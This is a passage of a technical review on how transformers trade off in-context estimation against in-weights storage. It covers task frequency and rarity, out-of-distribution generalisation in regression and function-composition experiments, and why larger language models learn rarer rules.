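ΔL is how much lower retrieval's training loss is than estimation's, and ΔC is how much more complex retrieval is. To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code for each predictor along with any data it needs, and raised the compressed size to a power β. Retrieval needs the full list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, ΔC dominates and favours estimation. As t grows, retrieval's advantage in loss accumulates and eventually outweighs ΔC.

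They fitted only α, β and γ in each setting, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula then closely predicted how transformers behaved on balls and urns, regression and a classification task, including under conditions left out of the fit. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the models' predictions.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which retrieval takes over:

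t* = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Since α lies between 0 and 1, t* grows faster than the ratio inside the brackets. If α were one half, doubling the ratio would quadruple t*. In the balls-and-urns experiments, t* grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two measured points came later than predicted. Wider feedforward blocks led to more retrieval, which appears in the fit as a smaller penalty for complexity.

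Wurgaft and colleagues also found that models with many urns kept moving slowly towards retrieval. They contrast this with the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where extra training above the threshold moved the model away from retrieval. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the formula implies that the regression models would also eventually move back towards retrieval, as long as retrieval gave any reduction in loss.

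This broadly agrees with the other accounts: a predictor that needs a long list of tasks is complex, takes longer to learn and takes up more of the network. The accounts make different predictions when only one of these factors changes. Slowing the gradient for the induction head doubled K₁* without changing the losses or complexities of the two predictors. The formula could account for this only if its parameters were refitted. This result favours the speed account at the first boundary, although Wurgaft and colleagues don't apply their formula to the earliest part of training and have not yet extended it to the four strategies for Markov chains.

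Training on 5,000, 6,000 and 8,000 chains for as long as possible would test whether the second boundary is a storage limit. If there is a storage limit at 7,000 chains, the waiting time should rise sharply as K approaches it, and a model trained on 8,000 chains should never retrieve. In the loss-complexity formula, the waiting time becomes infinite only if ΔL falls to zero. By the calculation above, ideal retrieval still has an advantage of 0.16 nats per state at 7,000 chains, so under the formula the waiting time should grow smoothly past that number.

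### Longer training with common and rare tasks

Apart from the 2024 theory, these accounts rest on tasks or items of equal frequency. What follows applies them to unequal frequencies by inference.

At K₁*, each of 94 chains supplies about 1% of the data. If the speed limit depends on this share, a model should store chains well above 1% before its induction head forms, and rarer ones only afterwards, if at all. Storing the common tasks should delay estimation without preventing it. Once a model has stored the three common dice in the earlier mixture, most of the remaining error comes from the other 10% of sequences. By Nguyen and Reddy's equations, estimation would then develop about a tenth as fast. They make a related point about Zipf distributions with an exponent of 1 or less, where rare items that the network hasn't memorised dominate the loss and favour in-context learning.

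The storage limit is harder to translate because it is a number of tasks. Gibson and colleagues estimated that the proportion of chains stored falls to zero as K grows, which suggests that equally common chains interfere with each other. If the network had room for a fixed number of chains, the number stored would level off instead. With unequal frequencies, the common chains would influence the weights more, so a model might store those and estimate the rest, even with far more than 7,000 chains in total.

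With longer training, rarer tasks should move from estimation to storage. If every task must appear the same number of times before it is stored, the training time needed is inversely proportional to the task's share of the data, so a rare die in the mixture with N = 1,000 takes 3,000 times as long as a common one. For a Zipf distribution with exponent 1 over 12,800 items, each doubling of training would double the number of stored items and shift another 7% of the data to storage. Storing all 12,800 items would take 1,280 times as long as storing the ten most common.

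The loss-complexity account suggests an even longer wait. If each stored task adds the same complexity but lowers the loss only in proportion to its share, applying the formula to one task at a time gives a waiting time that grows as (1/share)^(1/(1−α)). With α at one half, the rare die would take 9 million times as long as the common one, instead of 3,000 times. Measuring when tasks of different frequencies move to storage could therefore help distinguish the accounts.

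The 2022 Omniglot experiment of Chan and colleagues doesn't show whether the model would eventually have memorised the rarer classes. Recall outside the ten most common classes was at chance, but that result is an average over steps 400,000 to 500,000. A test would have to track individual frequency ranks through a much longer run and check whether success in context already relies on something stored about the rare item. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) offers a way to check for this reliance by replacing a token's learned vector with a random one. It treats rare tokens as lying between fully trained tokens and random ones, so a model that succeeds with rare tokens might still fail with random ones.

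Whether the estimating circuit survives should depend on how much of the data comes from tasks the model hasn't stored. At exponent 1, tasks beyond the thousand most common make up about a quarter of the data, enough to give the circuit a steady gradient. At exponent 2, tasks beyond the hundred most common make up only 0.6%. If storing and estimating compete for the same layer, or weight decay erodes the estimating circuit, that may be too little data to maintain it. The model would then lose its ability to estimate new tasks while it still had thousands of rare ones left to store.

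## How far estimation from context reaches beyond the training tasks

Most of the tests so far used new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Estimation from context would be far more useful if it also worked on tasks unlike any in training. Small transformers can do this within one family of tasks, once training covers enough of the family. They do much worse on combinations of families, unless training includes at least one such combination.

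### Training on part of a family

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests transformers on linear regression tasks outside the region they were trained on. Each task is a vector of length 1 with ten coefficients, so the tasks form a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap of this sphere, which contains every vector within an angle φ of a fixed direction. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve networks, with φ rising from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), and drew a new task for every training sequence. They tested each network across the whole sphere in bands 5° wide.

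If the first axis points to the centre of the cap, the cap contains the vectors whose first coefficient is at least cos φ. At 15° this coefficient is above 0.96, so the tasks are nearly the same. At 90° it is never negative, and at 120° it goes down to −0.5. The task directly opposite the centre has a first coefficient of −1.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did almost equally well everywhere, including the region opposite the cap's centre. When the outputs contained noise with a variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

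The ideal predictor for the training data, which applies Bayes' rule with the training distribution as its prior, could not learn a task outside the cap. Its prior gives such tasks zero probability, and no number of examples can change that. With a 120° cap and a task opposite the centre, the nearest vector in the cap is 60° away. Predicting with that vector gives a mean squared error of 2 − 2cos 60° = 1, which is no better than always predicting zero, whereas the trained network's error was close to zero. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more also beat the ideal predictor in this region, although their errors stayed large until the cap was much wider. Networks in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues also did well on new tasks because they failed to reach the ideal solution for their training data.

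The specialised networks' one advantage was that they predicted tasks from their own cap better than ordinary least squares when the prompt contained only a few examples. Least squares assumes nothing about the ten coefficients and needs ten noise-free examples to determine them. The general networks performed much like least squares but still had a small error after ten examples.

By the geometry of the sphere, a 120° cap in ten dimensions contains about 94% of all tasks, so the network had to extrapolate to only 6%, which makes the transition less impressive. Training on a 105° cap, which contains 78%, was not enough for it to extrapolate to the rest. But Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions and found the transition near 120° each time, even though a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions. The range of coefficients in training therefore seems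 to matter more than the share of tasks.

Training tasks that span every direction do not guarantee that a transformer will learn a general procedure. Even vectors from a 15° cap have at least a small component along each of the ten axes. Such tasks should be enough for the one-layer network of Lu and colleagues to learn a general procedure, given plenty of data and long, noise-free prompts, but a full transformer can specialise in the cap instead. Early in training on a 45° cap, it used only the part of each input that lay along the cap's central direction.

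Transformers have more difficulty with directions missing from the training data. Hill, Eyre and Creager found that transformers failed on test vectors at right angles to the training vectors, in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025), cited by Goddard and colleagues. This agrees with the theory of Lu and colleagues.

These networks never saw the same task twice. To see how the width of the cap interacts with the number of tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks on fixed pools of 4 to 2,048 tasks. They counted generalisation as good if the error was below 1% of the largest possible error, and found three outcomes:

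| Training pool | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks | Poor | Poor |
| Enough tasks, narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Enough tasks, wide cap | Good | Good |

The outcome for tasks opposite the cap depended on both the cap's width and the number of training tasks, as the boundary ran diagonally across the grid. Wide caps with few tasks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks were too far apart. Even the largest pool is well below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but networks do well on new tasks with far fewer training tasks than that.

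Networks with two, three and ten layers all made the transition at about 120°, but the angle depended on the kind of task. It was about 135° when the network had to predict a yes-or-no label instead of a number. For small nonlinear functions with 12 parameters, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on whether all the parameters came from one sphere or each layer's parameters came from a separate sphere. The 120° figure is therefore specific to noise-free linear regression, though some transition appeared in every setting. Language tasks have no obvious equivalent of the angle between two coefficient vectors.

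### Unusual tasks and seldom-sampled tasks

A task can be rare because it seldom appears in training or because its parameters are unusual. In the mixture of common and rare dice, each rare die supplies only 0.01% of the sequences when N = 1,000, but its bias comes from the same distribution as the biases of the common dice, so the network sees many similar dice. A die that lands on one face at least 90% of the time has unusual parameters. If all biases are equally likely, about six dice in 100,000 are this lopsided, so a pool of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none.

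Rarely sampled tasks are hard to memorise, but a network that has learned to count in context can handle them as well as any others. It has trouble with unusual tasks, because they produce extreme counts that were uncommon in training. A language can also be rare without being unusual. Faroese and Basque both make up a tiny part of most training text, but Faroese closely resembles Icelandic, while Basque has no known relatives.

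*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) is about tasks with unusual parameters. Its main question is how quickly the probability of a task should fall with distance from the centre of the family. The probability falls very fast in a normal distribution, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as a Student's t-distribution with few degrees of freedom ν, it falls slowly enough for extreme tasks to appear occasionally.

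The first theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor with the training distribution π as its prior. After T examples from a task θ*, its average error in identifying the task is at most

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (1/T) × ln(1/π(θ*)) + a term that does not depend on the shape of π

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how the theorem measures error. The quantity ln(1/π(θ*)) plays the same role as the 8 nats that separated a rare die from a common one before any rolls. It is the evidence that the examples must supply to overcome the prior.

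The table gives this quantity for a task with a single parameter. Both distributions have a variance of 1, and the t-distribution has ν = 3.

| Distance from the centre | ln(1/π), normal | ln(1/π), heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

At a distance of 2, the normal prior is slightly better. At a distance of 10, this part of the bound is about five times as large for the normal prior, so the ideal predictor may need about five times as many examples.

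A second theorem bounds how much worse a trained network does on the whole distribution than on its N training tasks. For a fixed prompt length, the bound shrinks as 1/√N, but heavier tails make it larger. For this t-distribution, about one task in 300 lies more than 5 from the centre, and about one in 2,400 lies more than 10 away. A pool of 500 tasks would contain one or two beyond 5 and probably none beyond 10. The network then has almost no distant tasks to learn from, and the few extreme ones it does see can distort its training.

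Azizian and Hasan tested both predictions by training transformers on regression tasks drawn from distributions with equal variance but different tails, then moving the test tasks away from the centre. When every training sequence used a new task, the lightest tails gave the lowest error for small shifts and heavier tails did better for large ones. When the training tasks came from a small pool, heavy tails no longer had an advantage. The first result also held for a random process that drifts back towards a mean, where each task sets the mean and the speed of return.

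The runs with endless new tasks separate the two kinds of rarity. No task recurred, so the network saw every task equally rarely, but its error still depended on how far the test tasks were from the centre.

Azizian and Hasan suggest that their trade-off also explains the Omniglot results of the first Chan group, where skewed training data affected in-context learning. The comparison is doubtful because the Zipf exponent in those experiments set how often each character appeared, not how unusual it was. In-context learning also declined steadily as the exponent rose, whereas under the trade-off it should have improved first.

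The theorem about identifying tasks has another limit. If π(θ*) is zero, the ideal predictor's error may not approach zero however long the prompt is, but the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on wide caps solved such tasks. Trained networks only approximate the ideal predictor, and outside the training region they can do better than it.

### Matching training tasks to test tasks

Wider coverage isn't always better either. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025), the one-layer network of Lu and colleagues trains on regression tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. The test tasks can vary differently. The matrices C_train and C_test record how much the training and test tasks, respectively, vary in each direction.

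One part of the error depends on the training tasks and on the total amount of test variation, whatever its direction. The other part measures mismatch. A simplified version of the mismatch is

mismatch = (1/d) × trace of (C_test × C_train⁻¹)

where d is the number of dimensions. Suppose there are two directions and the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the mismatch is (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. If all the test variation, 2 in total, lies in the weak direction, it is (2/0.2)/2 = 5. If it all lies in the strong direction, it is (2/1.8)/2 ≈ 0.56. The network therefore does better on the strongest training direction alone than on the distribution it trained on.

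The exact measure replaces C_train⁻¹ with a more complicated matrix, because a network can't learn C_train perfectly from a limited number of tasks, short prompts and noisy outputs. Letey and colleagues tested the exact measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention and feedforward blocks, and its rank correlation with the transformer's error across many test distributions was 0.99. The simplified version reached 0.96, so most of the effect comes from how well the strong and weak directions match.

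More training tasks lowered the error when the two distributions matched well, but could raise it when they matched badly. One plausible reason is that a network trained on more tasks learns more accurately which directions are weak in training, and so learns to give less weight to evidence for them.

This also means that the test distribution isn't always the best one to train on. With few tasks, concentrating them in the strongest test directions gave a lower error than copying the test distribution, because the network learned a few important directions well instead of many badly. The advantage faded as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration was harmful. Similarly, Azizian and Hasan found that spreading tasks widely helps only when there are enough of them to fill the space. Neither paper gives a way to calculate how many tasks that would take for text.

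### Combining known families

In all of these experiments, the test tasks had the same form as the training tasks. Early work on new forms had poor results. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested whether transformers trained on certain families of functions could learn weighted averages of them from a prompt. Earlier studies had found that a transformer trained on one or two families could use the examples to select the right family. According to *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Yadlowsky and colleagues found that this ability extended only weakly to the averages. Goddard and colleagues likewise report that the transformers largely failed, even with diverse training tasks.

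Zhang and colleagues asked how much training on combinations would fix this. They use "task" for a family of functions, such as all multiples of sin x, and "problem" for a set of families, such as all sums of two known families. They can then separate three kinds of generalisation: to new functions within a family, to new families within a problem the network has partly seen, and to an entirely new problem.

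They trained two small GPT-2 networks on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One network also trained on multiples of sin 3x, and the other on weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both had the same amount of data.

Both networks fitted the single functions well. On combinations that neither had seen, the network trained without combinations had an average squared error of about 0.051 after 30 to 39 examples, compared with about 0.0017 for the network trained on one combination. On the sum of all four functions, the first network's error was 0.184 and the second's was 0.0007. However, the network trained without combinations did slightly better on sums of sin x and cos x.

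Training on one kind of combination was enough to teach the network something general about adding functions. The learning was incomplete, since the error on unseen combinations was still about 40 times the error on single functions. Without noise, least squares with the four functions as inputs would fit any of these sums exactly from four suitable examples.

The sums also belong to a larger family of functions of the form a sin x + b cos x + c sin 2x + d cos 2x. Multiples of single functions are the cases in which three of the four coefficients are zero. The training tasks therefore lie along the four axes of this family, and the combinations lie between them. Whether a test task comes from a new family or an untrained region of a known one depends partly on how one describes the tasks. As with narrow caps, training on tasks that spanned every direction did not produce a general solution,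 probably because a network trained on one function at a time can do well by identifying the function and estimating its coefficient.

Products of functions do not fit this description, and they were harder. After training on four kinds of product, a network's error on three unseen products averaged 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a network trained on no products. Compositions, which feed the output of one function into another, were harder still. Training on four of them only halved the average error, from 0.033 to 0.016, while random guesses gave 0.063. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the inner function changes the range of inputs that the outer one receives.

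Pretraining on text did not remove the limitation. LLaMA-3 could not learn compositions from the prompt after fine-tuning on single functions, but it could after fine-tuning on a few other compositions.

Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in more practical tasks, but with weaker evidence. They trained LLaMA-2 models to call software tools, using either requests for a single tool or requests that combine several. On new multi-tool requests, adding 16 examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 24.1% to 26.3% for the model trained on single tools, and from 29.0% to 32.0% for the one trained on combinations. Most of the difference between the models was present without any examples, and training on combinations increased the benefit of the examples by 0.8 percentage points.

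In a translation experiment, models trained from scratch on English and German were tested on sentences that mixed the two languages. Training on other mixed-language translations improved the results, but again most of the gain didn't depend on examples in the prompt. For ordinary German-to-English translation, the model trained on exactly that task still did best.

### New tasks for language models

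Language models train on so much text that a test task may not be new to them. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Illusion or Algorithm?* by building tasks from random tokens. They tested the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and several Llama 3 models (up to 8 billion), using 1,000 prompts for each version of a task.

In the simplest task, copying, the prompt contains a random string, then other random tokens, then the string again without its last token, which the model has to supply. In a harder version, the string contains a stretch of random tokens that differs when the string repeats. Another task gives lists of four tokens, each followed by the token at a position that is the same in every list, and the model has to infer which position to copy. In the last task, each list contains one of two marker tokens, and the model has to give the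 label that goes with that marker.

| Task | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated string (10 tokens) | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same with 10 changed tokens inside | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Copy the first of four tokens | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Copy the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Copy the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Copy the last | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Label a marker, with no other tokens | 99.4% | 100% |
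| Label a marker among 10 other tokens | 66.9% | 71.8% |

The near-perfect copying can't come from memorised text, because random strings of this length almost certainly never occurred in training. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation. That holds for the strings, but copying itself is extremely common in text. Names, phrases and whole sentences recur in most documents, and an induction head learned from them works on random strings too. A new random string is therefore more like a new example of a familiar task, such as a newly drawn die, than a new kind of task.

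Copying the second or third token is closer to an unfamiliar rule, and the models mostly failed at it. Pythia 12B was right about 25% of the time, close to what choosing one of the four tokens at random would achieve. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Two further tasks required the model to combine the prompt with stored knowledge. One asked for translations of common words after a few translated pairs. The other asked the model to imagine that two countries had swapped capitals and name the new capital of one of them, without that capital appearing in the prompt. Copying appeared between 512 and 1,000 training steps in Pythia 12B, but translation improved gradually until late in training, and steadily with model size. Using a rule that draws on stored facts requires both the facts and the ability to follow the prompt,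 so it is not surprising that this takes longer to learn.

### Copying rare tokens

Niu and colleagues found that copying depends on which tokens make up the string, so induction heads do not work equally well on every token. They had no frequency counts for the training text, so they used each token's number in the model's vocabulary to estimate frequency. The method that builds the vocabulary adds common pieces of text first, so tokens with low numbers are usually frequent.

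Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of about −0.76 for Pythia 12B and −0.70 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Copying developed first on frequent tokens. The gap between frequent and rare tokens then narrowed until about step 20,000 of 143,000, where it settled. It was about the same size in larger and smaller models.

Niu and colleagues argue that the models are therefore not carrying out a strict symbolic algorithm, and that more training or larger models won't close the gap. The first claim is well supported, but the second extrapolates from models of up to 12 billion parameters.

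Frequency may not be the whole explanation either. The models copied whole words better than tokens from any part of the vocabulary, even the most frequent ones. Many tokens are fragments of words, and a random string of fragments may be harder to process for reasons unrelated to frequency.

An induction head could still be doing the copying, because both its steps use vectors that the network learned in training. A rarely seen token may have a vector that is hard to tell apart from others. A general copying procedure can work on representations that are not general, so estimation from context can still depend on how often the model has seen the parts of a task.

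### Why natural text makes storage hard to rule out

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a natural corpus, and a text search can't produce one. A search can show whether a particular example appeared, but the same task can appear in many other wordings. A model asked to sort film reviews may have learned the rule from book reviews, star ratings or arguments about restaurants, none of which would match a search for the test questions.

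Many developers also keep their training data secret. Even when the data is public, Niu and colleagues think it is impossible to rule out contamination completely in a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens. They cite a survey of widely used benchmarks that found between 1% and 45% of the test material in training data.

Testing a model on random tokens makes it unlikely that the model has seen the particular sequences before, but it may still have seen the rules behind them. Experimenters can instead put a made-up task into the training text of an open model such as OLMo, so that they know how often it occurred. Without such control, good performance on an apparently new task could come from estimation, from retrieval of a stored task or from a combination of stored parts. Poor performance is easier to interpret, because it at least shows that the model had neither a reliable stored copy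 of the task nor a procedure that worked.

### Rare words with and without help from the prompt

Counting words is much easier than counting tasks, especially in a small corpus. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, used two corpora of 10 million and 100 million words from BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on about as much text as a child might encounter. They tested eight kinds of model, one of each kind per corpus, making 16 small models with roughly 125 million parameters each.

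The test of meaning takes two sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swaps their nouns. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the altered one, so guessing scores 50%. The swapped words come from the same frequency range, and the ranges run from words that occurred once in training to words that occurred more than 512 times.

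Accuracy on the rarest words was about 30 percentage points lower than on the most common ones, but still above chance. The models may have used familiar parts of the words, or learned something from a single occurrence. Models trained on the larger corpus did better on words with the same number of occurrences, so the other text evidently helped them learn more from each occurrence.

Algayres and colleagues then placed one training sentence containing the rare word before each test sentence. For words that had occurred fewer than eight times, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Fifteen of the 16 models improved, by between 1 and 13 points. The models had already trained on those sentences, so the prompt only supplied information that their weights had not retained or that they could not recall.

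The method improved results only on tests of meaning for rare words. It usually made results worse for more frequent words, and for tests of grammar at every word frequency. When the model has already learned a word, an unrelated sentence may mostly interfere.

The researchers also chose the test items in a way that favours the prompt. They gave Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, a training sentence in which an invented word replaced the rare one, then asked it which of two new sentences used the invented word correctly. They kept only the items that it solved for both words, with the answers in either order. One sentence was therefore enough for a large model to recognise correct use of a word it had never seen, at least on these items. The small models gained only 5 points from the same kind of help, so they left much of the information in the prompt unused.

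## When rare tasks are learned in the weights

A sentence in the prompt can show a model how to use a rare word, but many prompts contain no such help. Suppose the training text occasionally includes three-word strings such as "address analyze pony" and "cavities misconduct provisional". The third word is "pony" if the first word ranks below the second in a hidden ranking of a hundred words, and "provisional" otherwise. Nothing in the prompt "resort misconduct" reveals the ranking, so a model must already have it in its weights to work out the third word.

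By the earlier definitions this is in-weights recall, whether the model has memorised individual strings or learned the ranking. Only a model that has learned the ranking can answer for pairs of words that it did not see in training.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted this task into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. (This is a different group from Huang, Cheng and Liang, who analysed rare inputs.) When the task was rare, only the larger models learned it. To explain why, the researchers first studied a network small enough to analyse exactly.

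### Which features a network keeps

The small network learns 32 linear regression tasks. Unlike in the earlier regression experiments, it receives a single input and the task's number, so it has no examples to learn from and doesn't need to identify the task. Each task depends on its own directions in the input, called features, which no other task uses. All tasks pass through one shared layer, whose width N limits how many features the network can keep.

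A feature's strength is the amount by which leaving it out raises the squared error on its task. The effect on the average loss also depends on how often the task occurs:

utility of a feature = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Because the features are at right angles, the total loss from leaving some out is the sum of their individual losses. The best network of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility.

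In one example, a common task has frequency 0.9 and its feature j has strength 1/j² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). A rare task has a single feature of strength 1. The network keeps the rare feature once it has room for all the common features with higher utility.

| Frequency of the rare task | Common features with higher utility | Width at which the rare feature enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 10 |
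| 0.0001 | 94 | 95 |
| 0.000001 | 948 | 949 |

At a frequency of 0.01, for instance, the rare feature ranks tenth, because its utility falls between those of the ninth common feature (0.9/81 = 0.011) and the tenth (0.9/100 = 0.009). Making the task a hundred times rarer raises the necessary width about tenfold.

Complex tasks need more width because their output depends on many weaker features. If the rare task at frequency 0.01 also had features of strength 1/j², its second feature would have a utility of 0.0025 and would enter at width 20. A complex task can therefore be learned after a simpler, rarer one. When Huang and colleagues varied the complexity of the tasks, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

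They also tested the rule with 32 tasks of one feature each, where a network of width N should learn exactly the N most common tasks. The results matched this almost perfectly. In the main experiment, training for ten times as many steps did not help with the tasks the network had left out. It still did about as badly on them as if it had always predicted the average. Yet every task was simple enough for the network to learn, so competition from other tasks kept it from learning the rare ones.

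Scaling laws for language models show a similar limit. They approximate the loss as L₀ + A/P^α + B/D^β, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Unlimited data removes B/D^β but not A/P^α, so a smaller model should always miss something that a larger one learns. Huang and colleagues use this only as motivation, since the formula may not hold for unlimited data.

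### What a network forgets between rare batches

The utility rule describes the best final network, but training also has to get there from a few scattered examples. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single hidden neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the angle between the neuron's direction and the common task's feature, so that θ = 0 serves only the common task and 90° only the rare one. An update on the rare task increases θ. Each update on the common task then multiplies a small θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G common updates,

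remaining θ ≈ e^(−2ηG) × initial θ

With η = 0.01, the neuron retains 82% of what it learned about the rare task after a gap of 10 updates, and 14% after a gap of 100. With two neurons, each can specialise in one task.

In a wider network, the common tasks interfere less because they have little left to learn. Huang and colleagues prove that

size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2√(μδ)

where μ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the loss that remains on the common tasks. Once δ is close to zero, common batches hardly change the weights. In the theories of copying, low remaining error slowed the growth of a new circuit. Low error on common tasks here protects what the network has learned about rare ones.

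If the rare feature has less utility than every common feature the network keeps, the network learns a little from each rare batch and then loses it as training brings back the common features. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop.

To isolate the effect of the gap, they withheld the rarest task for G steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. The task made up about 0.06% of the data whatever the gap. With 512 examples per batch, a gap of 64 steps meant about 20 rare examples at once, and a gap of 1,280 steps meant about 400. They then measured how much of the rare task's features the shared layer contained.

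With the longest gap between rare batches, networks of every width learned something from each one. Narrow networks lost almost all of it before the next rare batch, while wide networks accumulated it. Longer gaps reduced how much of the rare task networks of every width retained at the end of training, but the decline was much steeper in narrow networks.

The gap also changes how many updates the rare examples produce. A single batch of 400 produces one update, whereas 20 batches of 20 produce 20. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, limited the size of each update, so the network may have learned less from the large batch. But the decay between batches shows that forgetting was at least part of the cause.

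Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, distinguish forgetting from lack of capacity more clearly. They trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on four tasks in succession: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. Training on each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, it retained all four. The model evidently had enough capacity for them, but needed continued training on the earlier tasks to retain them.

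Reminding a model of what it had learned didn't prevent forgetting once the model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models on English and some Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on text the models had generated. The model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but the one first trained on 17,000 could improve its Spanish only at the expense of its English. The room for a rare task therefore depends on how much the model has already learned as well as on its size.

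### Rare rules in language model training

For the language model experiment, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models of five sizes from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of public text. The models differed mostly in width, since all but the smallest had 16 layers. They inserted one of two tasks into the training text, each based on a hidden assignment of the numbers 0 to 99 to a hundred random tokens. The comparison task is the ranking described above. In modular addition, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100.

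Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half went into the training text and the other half served as a test. Guessing is right 50% of the time on comparison and 1% of the time on addition.

The frequency of the inserted task ranged from 0.0078 to 0.000000024. At the lowest frequency, one pair appeared every ten batches. A full run had about 50,000 batches, so a run at that frequency included about 5,000 pairs, and each training pair appeared once on average.

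Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones, and were also more accurate on pairs held out of training. On the comparison task, when each batch contained ten to a hundred pairs, models of all sizes had about the same task loss once they predicted ordinary text equally well; the larger ones just got there sooner. With one pair per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values.

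This levelling off is stronger evidence of a lasting limit than slow learning would be. However, Huang and colleagues extended training tenfold only for the regression network, so the smaller language models might still have improved with longer training.

They repeated the gap experiment with the comparison task, inserting anything from one pair in every batch to 100 pairs in every hundredth batch, so the overall frequency stayed the same. The longer gaps raised the task loss, while the shorter ones made almost no difference.

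They also looked for interference in the gradients. Using the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they calculated which direction the weights would have to move to improve performance on it, and compared this with the gradient from ordinary text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the model with 1 billion parameters it was 0.00008 ± 0.02, so ordinary text hardly affected the task. In the model with 20 million parameters it was 0.10 ± 0.09.

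When a batch contained task pairs, the similarity between its total gradient and the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, and most of it came from chance overlap with ordinary text.

This is weaker evidence than the gap experiment. A positive similarity means that ordinary text pushes the weights towards the task, so the average of 0.10 would help the model learn it. Only the large swings in similarity suggest interference. Random directions also tend to be closer to a right angle in a larger space, and the larger model's hidden states had 2,048 dimensions, compared with 192 in the smaller model. This is consistent with small models having less room, but it doesn't show that the overlap prevented learning. A direct test would be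 to remove the overlap from the small model's updates and check whether it then learns the task.

Huang and colleagues call their language model results supporting evidence. They did not test larger models, or models trained for unusually long relative to their size. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and tasks that are much rarer might behave differently. They also did not vary task complexity in the language model experiments, because it is hard to define for natural tasks. They see their account as complementing explanations based on what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data.

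Another limit is that the theory's tasks share no features, so a common task can only compete with a rare one. In real text, a model may also learn things from common tasks that it needs for rare ones.

### From memorised pairs to a rule

Accuracy on the held-out pairs shows whether a model has learned the rule, since memorising 5,000 pairs doesn't give it the answers to the rest. On modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which accuracy on new examples rises long after a model has fitted its training examples.

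High accuracy on held-out pairs went along with internal features suited to the task. For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that represented a token's position in the ranking. When they replaced the value along this direction with one from another prompt, the model answered as if the token had changed in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they found sine and cosine waves over the hundred numbers, which other researchers had already found in networks that learned this task.

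Remembering pairs may still help a model find the rule. If one training string shows that "address" ranks below "analyze", and a later one shows that "analyze" ranks below "resort", then "address" must rank below "resort". A model can combine the two strings only if it has kept something from the first when it sees the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn rare rules partly because they keep such traces long enough for them to accumulate. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the related argument that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

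The experiments support this only indirectly. The regression network receives fresh random inputs at every step, so between rare batches it keeps a partly learned feature rather than a particular example. In the language models, longer gaps hurt learning, but nobody removed the memorised pairs to test whether the rule would still form.

### Memorising sequences that have no rule

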